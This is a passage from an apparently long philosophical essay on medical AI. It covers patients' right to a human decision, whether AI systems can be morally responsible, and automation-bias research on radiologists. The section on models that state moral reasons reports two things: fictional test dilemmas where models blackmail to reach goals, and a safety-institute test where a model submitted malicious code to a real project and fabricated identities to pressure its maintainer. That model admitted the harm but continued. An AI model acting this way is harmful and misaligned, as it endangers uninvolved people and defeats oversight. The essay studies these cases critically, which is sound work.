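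Susienka acknowledges that this harm builds up over many decisions, and she offers no data showing that it happens to doctors. It would also depend on what they did with the time they saved. A radiologist who no longer reads thousands of normal scans may lose some of her skill. But if she spends that time talking to frightened patients, she probably uses her moral capacities more than before.

### Tasioulas on judges and Plato's doctors

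In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, John Tasioulas (2024), a philosopher of law at Oxford, defends a right to a human decision mainly for courts, but he begins with medicine. He quotes Plato on two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors rush from one slave to the next, prescribing by trial and error and explaining nothing. Free doctors question the patient and his friends, explain the illness and prescribe only with consent. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a machine-learning system trained on a vast store of data. The slave doctor may cure people, but the free doctor also lets the patient take part in his own cure.

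Tasioulas also argues that a human judge commits herself to a decision in a particular case and can answer for it to the people involved. Those who design and deploy an AI judge are answerable for the system in general, but they have never considered the particular defendant. He concludes that an AI court would lack this kind of responsibility, which people have reason to value, even if people remained responsible in many other ways. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, add that a merciful sentence means more from a judge who can imagine having ended up in the dock herself.

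In Schmidt Sciences' interview *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas compares this right to trial by jury, which people support even if a panel of experts would reach better verdicts. He means a right to have a human decide in the first place, rather than to appeal to one afterwards. Governments have tended to endorse the weaker right to appeal. According to *The right to human decision*, guidelines from the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States, among others, call for human review of important automated decisions. European data protection law goes further, giving people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers several purposes this right might serve, including accuracy and dignity, and concludes that it has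 failed at all of them.

### Huq's objections

Susienka names the law professor Aziz Huq as an advocate of the right, but Huq argues against it in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He writes about American government decisions, such as who gets bail or welfare, but several of his objections also apply to medicine.

Dignity may be a reason to prefer a machine's decision. A person applying for welfare may have to reveal their failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes them, whereas a program does not look down on anyone. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Some patients might rather tell a machine than a doctor how much they drink.

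Another objection is that human review can add mistakes. From 2005, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that the government should fix the system, since a right of appeal mostly helps people with the money and knowledge to use it. He suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision.

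These are good replies to anyone who wants human decisions because they are kinder or catch more errors. They do less to answer Susienka, who thinks patients are owed a human decision even when it is no more accurate. Huq says that wanting to deal with a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference. That seems wrong about the daughter of the 84-year-old, who wants to know that somebody seriously considered whether her mother should live. But Huq is right to ask how many extra mistakes other patients would suffer if humans made these decisions. Tasioulas leaves open how much weight a human decision should have when a machine would be more accurate.

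### Finding a bleed and deciding what to do about it

Whether a man has blood in his skull is a question of fact, but whether to operate on the 84-year-old also depends on her values, because someone has to weigh the chance of a longer life against the risk of a life she would not have wanted.

Susienka does not discuss this distinction. Her central examples, a life sentence and a refusal to cover life-saving treatment, are decisions about what to do to someone. Tasioulas (2022) comes close to exempting diagnosis altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, he contrasts criminal sentencing with diagnosing cancer, where he suggests that accuracy may be "all-important" and that it largely doesn't matter whether a person or a machine provides it. Huq thinks that machines are unfit for decisions with an ethical element. So although Tasioulas and Huq disagree about the right to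 a human decision, both could let accurate software read a scan and leave the decision about surgery to a person.

Huq and Susienka have different reasons for leaving the decision to a person. Huq's reason is technical and has weakened since 2020. The JAMA essay by Emanuel and his co-authors, for instance, already lists recommending treatments among the tasks that language models do better than doctors. Better software would affect Susienka's reason only if it could also bear moral weight.

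Findings and decisions are not always easy to separate. De Boer and Kudina (2022), in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, argue that the debate concentrates on measurable risks and neglects "soft impacts", such as changes in what doctors regard as good practice. What counts as healthy depends partly on what instruments can detect. If software found specks of blood that no radiologist would have noticed, doctors would have to decide whether these were a disease, and some patients might receive treatment they did not need. Software can also carry medical practices from one country to another: oncologists in Taiwan found that Watson for Oncology, trained at a single New York hospital, tended to recommend American ways of prescribing, although Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects.

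People therefore have to decide what the software should look for and what should happen when it finds something. But they can decide much of this in advance for all patients, so this does not mean that a person must look at every scan.

In the brain-scan case, the right to a human decision applies to sending the man home, and the emergency doctor can respect it even if software alone read the scan. She has to examine him, treat "no bleed" as evidence and decide for herself that he will be safe. This argument is more permissive than the one about trust, which ruled out autonomous reading wherever a clear result normally settles what happens to the patient. Susienka requires the doctor to make the judgement her own, which she can do even when the evidence points overwhelmingly one way. A doctor who automatically discharged everyone the software cleared would not meet that requirement.

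### Signing off in a hurry

A radiologist who confirms "no bleed" after five seconds has approved a decision without making it herself. Susienka doubts that it is enough for a human to endorse the machine's output, even with the power to override it. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for systems they only partly control. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, one of England's most senior judges reports a French judge's similar concern that rules against automated decisions are easy to get around if a machine's output is presented as advice to an official who has no time to question it.

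Much medicine that involves no AI would also fail Susienka's standard. A radiologist on a night shift may read dozens of scans from people she will never meet, knowing little about what each result will mean for them. If respect required her to reflect on each patient's life, ordinary radiology would already be degrading its patients, which few people believe. This is another reason to apply the requirement to the doctor who decides on treatment, and to ask only that the radiologist read the scans carefully.

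### What patients would choose

If the software missed half as many bleeds as the radiologist, as in the earlier example, a patient who insisted on the radiologist would double his risk of a missed bleed so that someone he would probably never speak to could read his scan. It is hard to see how that would leave him better off. The choice is less clear-cut for the 84-year-old, because there is no agreed measure of which decision is accurate.

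The evidence these writers cite about people's preferences is thin and mostly not about patients. Huq mentions a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but a virtual appointment can still be with a human doctor. In the same year, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, it went back to human judgement, which found far fewer. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes, says the offenders she has worked with want a human judge even when they know the judge might make more errors, though she herself would choose the algorithm.

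Not everyone wants a human to decide. In a 2021 poll that Susienka cites, just over half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that preferences may also change as people get used to machines. To learn what patients want, researchers would need to tell them the error rates and ask how much extra risk they would accept to have a human decide. They would need to ask this separately about reading a scan and choosing a treatment.

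Susienka would not force a human decision on anyone. She accepts that some people may prefer an AI, for example because human officials have treated them unfairly. A conscious patient could therefore waive the right, but the unconscious 84-year-old woman could not, and her daughter might not know what she would have chosen.

### Patients with no doctor

A right to a human decision does little for people when no human is available to make it. Ober and Tasioulas recognise this problem in the courts, where India has a backlog of 30 million cases and Brazil has a backlog of 100 million. In a clinic that has a scanner but no radiologist, a scan may go unread without the software. Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option in an imperfect world, though she fears that relying on it will weaken the incentive to train and hire people.

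It would be perverse to refuse a patient the only available reading out of respect for his dignity. If anyone has wronged him, it is whoever could have provided more doctors but did not. A nurse or clinical officer at the clinic can still talk to him, consider the software's result and decide with him what to do. A city hospital that could afford a night radiologist but chose not to hire one has a much weaker excuse, because it created the shortage.

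## Whether an AI system could be morally responsible

The argument that AI cannot answer for its decisions, and so cannot be trusted with them, relies on the premise that AI systems are not appropriate targets of blame. Few people would dispute this about the software that missed the man's bleed, but whether it is true of every future system depends on what responsibility requires. If only a being with feelings can deserve blame, a system without feelings could not deserve it, however capable it was.

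### The usual conditions

On most accounts, a person is morally responsible for an action only if they controlled it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A surgeon whose hand slips in an earthquake does not deserve blame, because she could not control the movement, and neither does a nurse who unknowingly injects a drug that the manufacturer mislabelled.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of control in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. On their account, the process that led to an act must respond to reasons, but the person need not have been able to do something else. Responding to reasons takes both receptivity and reactivity. *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. *Reactivity* is the ability to act on those reasons. Fischer and Ravizza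 demand a good deal of receptivity but very little reactivity. It is enough that the same process would have led the person to act differently in some situation where there was good reason to. A radiologist who hurries through her scans to get home is reactive enough if she would have slowed down for a patient she knew to be in great danger. The process must also be her own, which excludes acts that result from hypnosis or brainwashing.

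The hospital's software is not receptive to reasons, since only the images affect its score. Even if it had the abilities that Fischer and Ravizza describe, it would probably have the same excuse as a careful radiologist, because it runs the same calculation on every scan and haste did not cause it to miss the bleed. A system that had the relevant information and acted against it would be a more serious candidate for blame.

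In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson described blame as part of a family of reactions, such as resentment and indignation, to the ill will or indifference people show in their actions. If someone steps on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped or despises me, but I resent him only in the second case. Strawson also noticed that we largely suspend these reactions towards some people, such as small children and the severely mentally ill, and think instead about how to manage, treat or train them.

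People already treat AI in this second way. When software makes a mistake, its makers retrain it or withdraw it. On Strawson's account, whether an AI system could be responsible depends on whether it could ever show ill will or indifference. Software that clears a scan is indifferent to the patient only in the way a falling rock is, and indifference seems to count against someone only if they were capable of caring.

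### Whether blame requires feeling

According to an ancient Greek story, the people of Thasos put up a statue of Theagenes, a famous athlete from the island. After Theagenes died, one of his enemies flogged the statue every night, until it fell on him and killed him. The enemy's sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians found it guilty and threw it into the sea.

Blaming an AI system can seem just as absurd. One explanation is that a responsible being must be conscious, be able to tell right from wrong and act accordingly, have a choice between options, and be *sentient*, meaning able to feel such things as pleasure and pain. On this view, sentience is the easiest of the four conditions to apply. Punishment works because people dislike being in prison, and a threat cannot influence something that doesn't dislike anything.

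The story does not show that sentience is what matters, because the statue lacked all four things. The point about incentives is also weaker than it looks. Blame can be fitting even when it influences nobody, as when a woman resents her dead father for how he treated her. Incentives can also work where blame is out of place, since a dog learns from treats. And developers routinely change a model's behavior by giving it numerical rewards during training, whether or not it feels anything. Punishment meant to hurt requires someone who can be hurt, but a person can deserve blame without deserving to suffer.

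Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, tests whether sentience matters for moral agency by considering a creature that lacks only sentience. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep its promises or betray its friends without ever feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz argues that a moral zombie would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble one because they make decisions that help or harm people but feel nothing.

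Véliz's main argument is about what it takes to act for a moral reason. Suppose you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it is hurting you. The zombie moves, but since it has never felt pain, she doubts that your pain was its reason for moving. In her view, a reason has to matter to someone before they can act on it, and nothing matters to a being without feelings. Its "values" would only be weighted items on a list. She says people need not have felt the very pain they cause, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

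A radiologist who feels nothing for her patients would still deserve blame for carelessness. Véliz can accept this, because the radiologist has felt pain and fear and so understands what she is risking. But a critic can say she is to blame because she knew that missing a bleed could kill someone and that it was her job to look for one. If so, it is unclear what her own past pain adds to the explanation.

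Véliz uses the example of psychopaths to challenge the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become a moral agent. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and report what other people consider wrong, yet they feel no remorse, and some philosophers deny that they are fully responsible. This is decent evidence that intelligence alone does not produce moral concern. It is weaker evidence about the role of sentience, since psychopaths do have feelings. Véliz answers that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and mentions research linking callousness to a high tolerance for pain.

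Like Hatherley, Véliz warns that talking about AI as if it were a responsible agent helps the people behind it avoid blame, and she adds that this encourages recklessness. She may be right, but a belief can be true and still have bad effects, so her warning doesn't show that an AI system could never be at fault. Blaming one party also doesn't have to reduce another's blame. If two doctors conspire to hide a mistake, each can be fully to blame.

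### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders try to avoid the question of feelings. They define an agent by three properties. It changes its state in response to its surroundings, it can change its state without an outside stimulus, and it can change the rules by which it does so. Whether something has these properties depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. For example, a hospital would see fixed rules in scan-reading software that can't learn after its sale, but an observer who also considers the software's training would see the rules change.

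Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. They propose to judge it by a threshold on what observers can measure. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. They call this "mind-less morality", and it could cover animals and organisations as well as software.

Véliz objects that we cannot call something a moral agent without asking whether it is responsible, because being responsible for one's moral actions is what makes someone a moral agent. Much of this disagreement is about how to use the term "moral agent". Floridi and Sanders say that an agent is "accountable" for the good or evil it is the source of, and that responsibility also requires the right intentional states. Their "accountability" is close to causal responsibility in Hart's classification, so they can call a system a moral agent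 and still agree that nobody should blame it. Their theory lets people judge what software does, but it does not refute the premise that AI systems are unfit for blame.

A medieval theory comes closer to challenging that premise. In National Catholic Reporter's *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, the philosopher David Danks and the computer scientist Mike Kirby consider a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian on its way to pick up a passenger. Medieval theologians asked how people designed by an all-knowing God could be responsible for their actions. They distinguished the intellect, which works out what can reasonably be done, from the will, which chooses among the options. On a rainy day, I use my intellect to work out that I should take an umbrella, and my will to choose the red one over the blue one. On this theory, I am less responsible for an action the more my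 intellect determines it.

Danks and Kirby suggest that developers supply an AI system's "intellect" by choosing how it learns and what it can do. In their view, if a self-driving taxi followed an explicit rule that its developers wrote for crosswalks, the developers are responsible. If the taxi met an oddly painted crosswalk, or learned something from its data that the developers had not intended, its own "will" was at work and the taxi is responsible. Danks and Kirby disagree with each other about what should follow in practice.

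The analogy confuses being unpredictable with having alternatives to choose between. No one at the developer could have predicted how the scan software would score a faint shadow, but given that image and its training, the software could produce only one score. Adding randomness would not help. Language models often pick each word partly at random, but raising the temperature, the setting that controls how much, does not make a model more responsible for what it writes. Danks and Kirby mention that many modern philosophers think even fully determined agents can be responsible if they have certain capacities, such as the ability to shape their own values. A taxi almost certainly cannot shape its own values, even if its driving is surprising.

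The theory would also give developers a bad incentive. A company could reduce its share of responsibility by letting a system learn its behaviour rather than writing rules for it, even if the learned behaviour was no safer.

### Whether companies only pass on responsibility

Companies are an awkward case for anyone who thinks responsibility requires feeling. People blame a company for an oil spill, and courts fine it, though the company itself feels nothing. A common answer is that the responsibility belongs to the people in the company, and treating the company itself as responsible is a convenient fiction.

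The philosopher Christian List rejects this answer. His *Group Responsibility* (2019) argues that some organised groups can be responsible for what they do, and that their responsibility does not reduce to that of individuals. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* applies the idea to machines. List defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Economists explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and List takes the success of such explanations as provisional evidence that firms really are agents.

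Agency is not enough for responsibility, since animals are agents too. List adds three conditions, none of them about feeling. The agent must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgements, have access to the information it needs, and control its choices. He thinks well-organised companies can meet these conditions with the help of bodies such as ethics committees. One can challenge such a company with moral reasons and get a reasoned answer.

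One of List's examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible. Someone who thinks companies only pass on responsibility can reply that if everyone was sloppy, there was plenty of individual blame and the courts failed to assign it.

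List's more technical argument is harder to answer. He cites mathematical results showing that a group cannot always reach consistent judgements if it settles each issue only by its members' views on that issue. An invented hospital committee shows how much a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. Its three members must decide whether to let the scan software work unsupervised at night. They agree to approve it if it meets three conditions, and to settle each condition by majority vote.

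| | Accurate enough? | Staff trained? | Errors tracked? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the committee as a whole approves the software, although all three members think the hospital should not use it. If companies only pass on responsibility, some person must still be at fault for this decision. Perhaps someone is, because the members could see that they all opposed the result and could have voted again, and somebody chose the voting rule. But if they had voted in separate meetings, under a rule that had worked well for years, the widow might find no individual who had behaved badly. List would say she could still blame the hospital.

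So a company's decisions are not always just the decisions of its members. It may still be true that whenever a company deserves blame, some person does too. The committee example makes that doubtful but doesn't disprove it.

Even if List is right about companies, it doesn't follow that an AI system could be morally responsible. Every company that can discuss right and wrong does so through people, who can feel guilt and sympathy. List acknowledges the worry that a group's ability to respond to moral reasons may come from its members, and replies that another mechanism could do the same job in a machine. That is possible, but companies are evidence only that a responsible agent need not have feelings itself. They don't show that an agent could be responsible if nobody within it felt anything.

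List also compares an AI system's designers to parents, who are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. This comparison works only if an AI system can become a moral agent, which is what List needs to prove. Parents stop being responsible because their child has become a moral agent, whereas a dog's owner remains responsible for the dog however independent it becomes.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives assume responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. This objection is convincing for software that reads scans, since a regulator can count the bleeds it misses, and an ability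 to discuss ethics would not help it find them. A system that chose between surgery and comfort care for an unconscious patient would need moral judgement much more. Whether the law should treat such a system as a person is a separate question, since the law already treats companies as persons for practical reasons.

### Models that can state moral reasons

Véliz wrote in 2021 that no one can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it differently. Language models have made that claim look dated. If a doctor tells one that her patient refuses blood transfusions, it will revise the treatment plan and explain the change, which scan-reading software cannot do. But this does not show whether the moral reasons a model states are the ones that guide what it does.

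Research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives some evidence that stated reasons and behaviour are connected. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. They trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. More examples of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

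They achieved the same improvement with a set of examples one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. So training a model to explain what someone else should do changed what it did itself. A model that had only memorised the right action for each kind of situation probably would not have improved in this way. One of List's suggestions was to train machines on situations paired with the right response, much as software learns from X-rays paired with diagnoses, but in these experiments the right responses alone taught the model little.

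Another explanation is that the training gave the model a better character to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues found that fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though a different name is not a moral reason to behave differently. If a doctor were honest only when people used her real name, we would doubt that she cared about honesty. Irrelevant details influence people too, so this does not show that the model ignores moral reasons, but its good behaviour depended partly on something other than those reasons.

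A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) revealed a wider gap between words and actions. To find out what models can do, AISI gives them access to the open internet and disables some safety filters. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The attack did not succeed.

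The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes what AISI found in October when it investigated further. Researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The model often agreed, when asked, that the attack would do harm, but it attacked anyway when allowed to continue. It attacked just as often when researchers rewrote the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. In its written reasoning, the model justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

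In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the model seems to have been receptive to a moral reason without reacting to it. But their account requires very little reactivity, and a different warning might have stopped the model, so we cannot conclude that it had none. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript and found that Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The runs in which Mythos 5 held back may have been due to chance, so they are not evidence that it responded to reasons. The other models' results show that not all language models behave this way.

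We would blame a person who behaved like this, just as we blame people who admit that something would hurt a stranger and then talk themselves into believing that the stranger isn't real. But with a person, we assume that whoever gave the answer also chose the act. Training may have shaped a model's answers to ethical questions without much changing how it pursues a task. If so, a good answer is little evidence about the process that led to the action, which is the process that has to respond to reasons. If a model writes well about a patient's right to refuse treatment, a hospital still needs to check whether the model's recommendations change when a patient refuses.

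### What would settle the question

Whether an AI system responds to reasons is mostly an empirical question. Researchers could give a medical model pairs of cases that differ in one morally relevant fact, such as whether the patient has refused surgery, and other pairs that differ only in an irrelevant one, such as the name of the hospital. If the model responds to reasons, its actions should change in the first kind of pair and stay the same in the second, including in situations unlike any in its training. Where researchers can trace the model's internal calculations, they could also check whether the relevant fact caused the change. Such tests can't determine how consistent a model has to be. People are often inconsistent and remain responsible, so someone has to argue for a standard.

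Whether an AI system has control and knowledge is also partly an empirical question. Tests can show whether a system has a piece of information and uses it, and whether its output depends on its own processing or on someone else's interference. But if control also requires the ability to shape one's own values, philosophers must first say what would count as a machine's own values. And if knowledge includes knowing what pain is like, as Véliz thinks, no test of behaviour could establish it, because a moral zombie, which acts like a moral agent but feels nothing, would pass every such test.

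Whether responsibility requires sentience is a conceptual question, so experiments on AI cannot answer it. Philosophers can only compare their theories with people's judgments about particular cases. A hypothetical surgeon has worked for 30 years, apologises for her mistakes and learns from them. One day she operates carelessly and a patient dies, and it turns out that she has never felt anything. The family may still blame her under List's conditions, but under Véliz's there is no one to blame. Many people would probably side with List at first, but they may find it hard to imagine such a surgeon without tacitly assuming that she has feelings.

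There is no accepted test for whether an AI system is sentient. Véliz puts the burden of proof on those who claim that a machine can feel, and thinks that feeling may require a body like ours. Anthropic has left the question open, saying in January 2026 that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). A model's own descriptions of its feelings are poor evidence either way, because it learned to write from people who describe theirs.

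People who deny that AI can be responsible do not always say whether they mean current systems or any possible system. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, write that no current AI system has autonomy in Immanuel Kant's sense, the capacity to give oneself moral law. They also call it a category mistake to treat AI as if it did, like asking whether one number is heavier than another. Numbers cannot have weight, so if the comparison is right, no future AI system could have this autonomy either. That stronger claim needs an argument about what AI is, not just evidence about today's systems. Their practical concern, that companies cite a system's "autonomous" behaviour to avoid scrutiny of their own decisions, does not depend on whether future AI could have Kantian autonomy.

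People would also have to consider how they should treat a sentient system. List thinks that a conscious AI system might deserve a stronger moral status than a company has, though he considers the possibility very hypothetical. A hospital that wanted a system it could fittingly blame might therefore have to consider what it owed that system.

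## Whether a supervising doctor can catch the system's errors

It makes little sense to blame current AI systems for their errors, so the usual compromise is to let them advise and keep a doctor in charge. That way the patient benefits from the software and someone can answer for the result. But people are normally responsible only for what they control. A supervising doctor controls the result only if she would notice when the software was wrong and overrule it. Experiments can show how often doctors do this.

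### The arithmetic of supervision

In the brain-scan case, the software clears 8,830 scans, ten of them wrongly. Suppose a radiologist reads these scans without seeing the software's results and catches 90% of the bleeds it missed. She finds nine, or one for every 981 scans. If she sees "no bleed" on the screen first, and this sways her into catching only 40%, she finds four, or one for every 2,208 scans.

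*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that reading a head scan with nothing wrong on it takes nearly eight and a half minutes on average. At that speed, the radiologist would spend about 138 hours on each bleed she found if she read independently, and about 310 hours if the software's result influenced her. A hospital that uses sign-off to save time will want her to read faster, but sign-off saves reading time only if she looks at the scans less closely than she would without the software.

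The estimates of nine and four bleeds caught are both too high if radiologists tend to miss the same bleeds as the software. Suppose two of the ten are too faint for any radiologist to see. The radiologist can then catch only 90% or 40% of the other eight, an average of 7.2 or 3.2 bleeds. That is one bleed caught for every 1,226 or 2,759 scans.

Studies of real scans suggest that doctors are more likely to miss the bleeds that software also misses. In Geneva, trainee radiologists read emergency head scans without access to the software's results. According to the figures in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, they missed 6 of the 53 bleeds that the software missed (11%), but only 6 of the 278 that it found (2%). Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms for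 detection of intracranial*, tested three products on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital. The best product missed 17 bleeds. The doctors who had read the scans first, mostly trainees, caught 10 of those 17 (59%), compared with 142 of the 159 that the product found (89%). At the 59% rate, the radiologist in the imagined hospital would find six of the ten missed bleeds. Both studies may understate the problem, because a scan counted as healthy if every reader and every product missed its bleed.

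In Moscow, by contrast, radiologists caught all 45 bleeds that the software missed, even though they could see its results. But nearly a third of the Moscow scans showed a bleed, so the radiologists had good reason to look hard. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies how people search images, says in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people reading scans miss a larger share of cases as a disease becomes rarer. Among the scans that the imagined software clears, only 1 in 883 shows a bleed.

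### Accepting wrong advice

The assumption that a swayed doctor catches 40% is close to what *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found for breast screening. Ten experienced British readers assessed the same 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The software had failed to mark 14 cancers. The typical reader caught 71% of these unaided but only 39% with the software. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at slightly fewer points per second in these images when they had the software (AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). However, the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the result may not carry over exactly to ordinary work.

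The same readers coped better with false alarms. On healthy mammograms that the software wrongly marked, they were right 39% of the time with the software and 21% without it. A reader can examine a marked area and dismiss the mark, but when the software misses a cancer or a bleed, there is no mark to examine. Sign-off is therefore a weak protection for the man with the headache, whose scan would have had no mark.

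An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), also found a large effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each of which came with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions came from the researchers, not from a real product. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with correct ones instead of with none, so the difference includes both the harm from bad advice and the benefit of good advice.

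Wrong advice can nevertheless be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below its level without AI.

Language models can mislead even doctors who have studied their weaknesses. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions. The other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors, and scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger than the average effect.

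In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw a language model's answers and the sources it cited, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65% of the time.

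Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no cited source supported the model's mistake, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, since a mistake that a source seems to support may simply be more tempting. But these doctors had checked the model's sources, as people usually recommend, and still gave up a right answer in most cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one.

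Doctors may be less suggestible at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a randomised trial in which a chatbot assisted real consultations. The researchers found no systematic differences between the notes of doctors who had its help and the notes of those who did not, so the doctors were probably not just copying its assessments. The comparison does not show whether they would have caught a serious mistake in those assessments.

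### Overriding correct advice

A supervisor can also do harm by ignoring software that is right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. Sometimes they also saw an AI's estimate, the patient's history or both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate.

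Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence. A simplified version of their model is:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = log(odds from her own reading) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which the AI's result should multiply the odds of disease. A radiologist who weighs it correctly has a *b* of 1, and one with automation bias has a *b* above 1. The radiologists in the study had a *b* below 1, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*.

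Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The AI detects something she overlooked, and its result should multiply those odds by 8, raising the probability to 67%. If her *b* is 0.5, she multiplies the odds by only the square root of 8, about 2.8, and reaches a probability of 41%.

The radiologists also made the mistake of treating the AI's result as independent evidence, though it came from the same X-ray they had read. Suppose the AI is responding mostly to a shadow that a radiologist has already taken into account. Its result then adds little and should multiply the odds by perhaps 1.5, for a probability of 27%. If she treats it as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by 2.8 as before and again reaches 41%. So a doctor can give AI too little weight in general and still give it too much in a particular case. According to Agarwal and colleagues' analysis,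 automation neglect on its own would only make AI less helpful, while double counting can make a doctor's decisions worse than they would have been without AI. In the experiment, the AI's estimates improved the radiologists' results when it was confident that a disease was absent, and worsened them when it was unsure.

Doctors therefore need a better way to tell good AI advice from bad, and telling them to trust AI more, or less, won't provide it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors adopted the model's correct advice in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted its incorrect advice in about the same share of cases where they had been right. Urging them to be more sceptical might lead them to resist more incorrect advice but also to reject more correct advice.

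### Losing the skill to supervise

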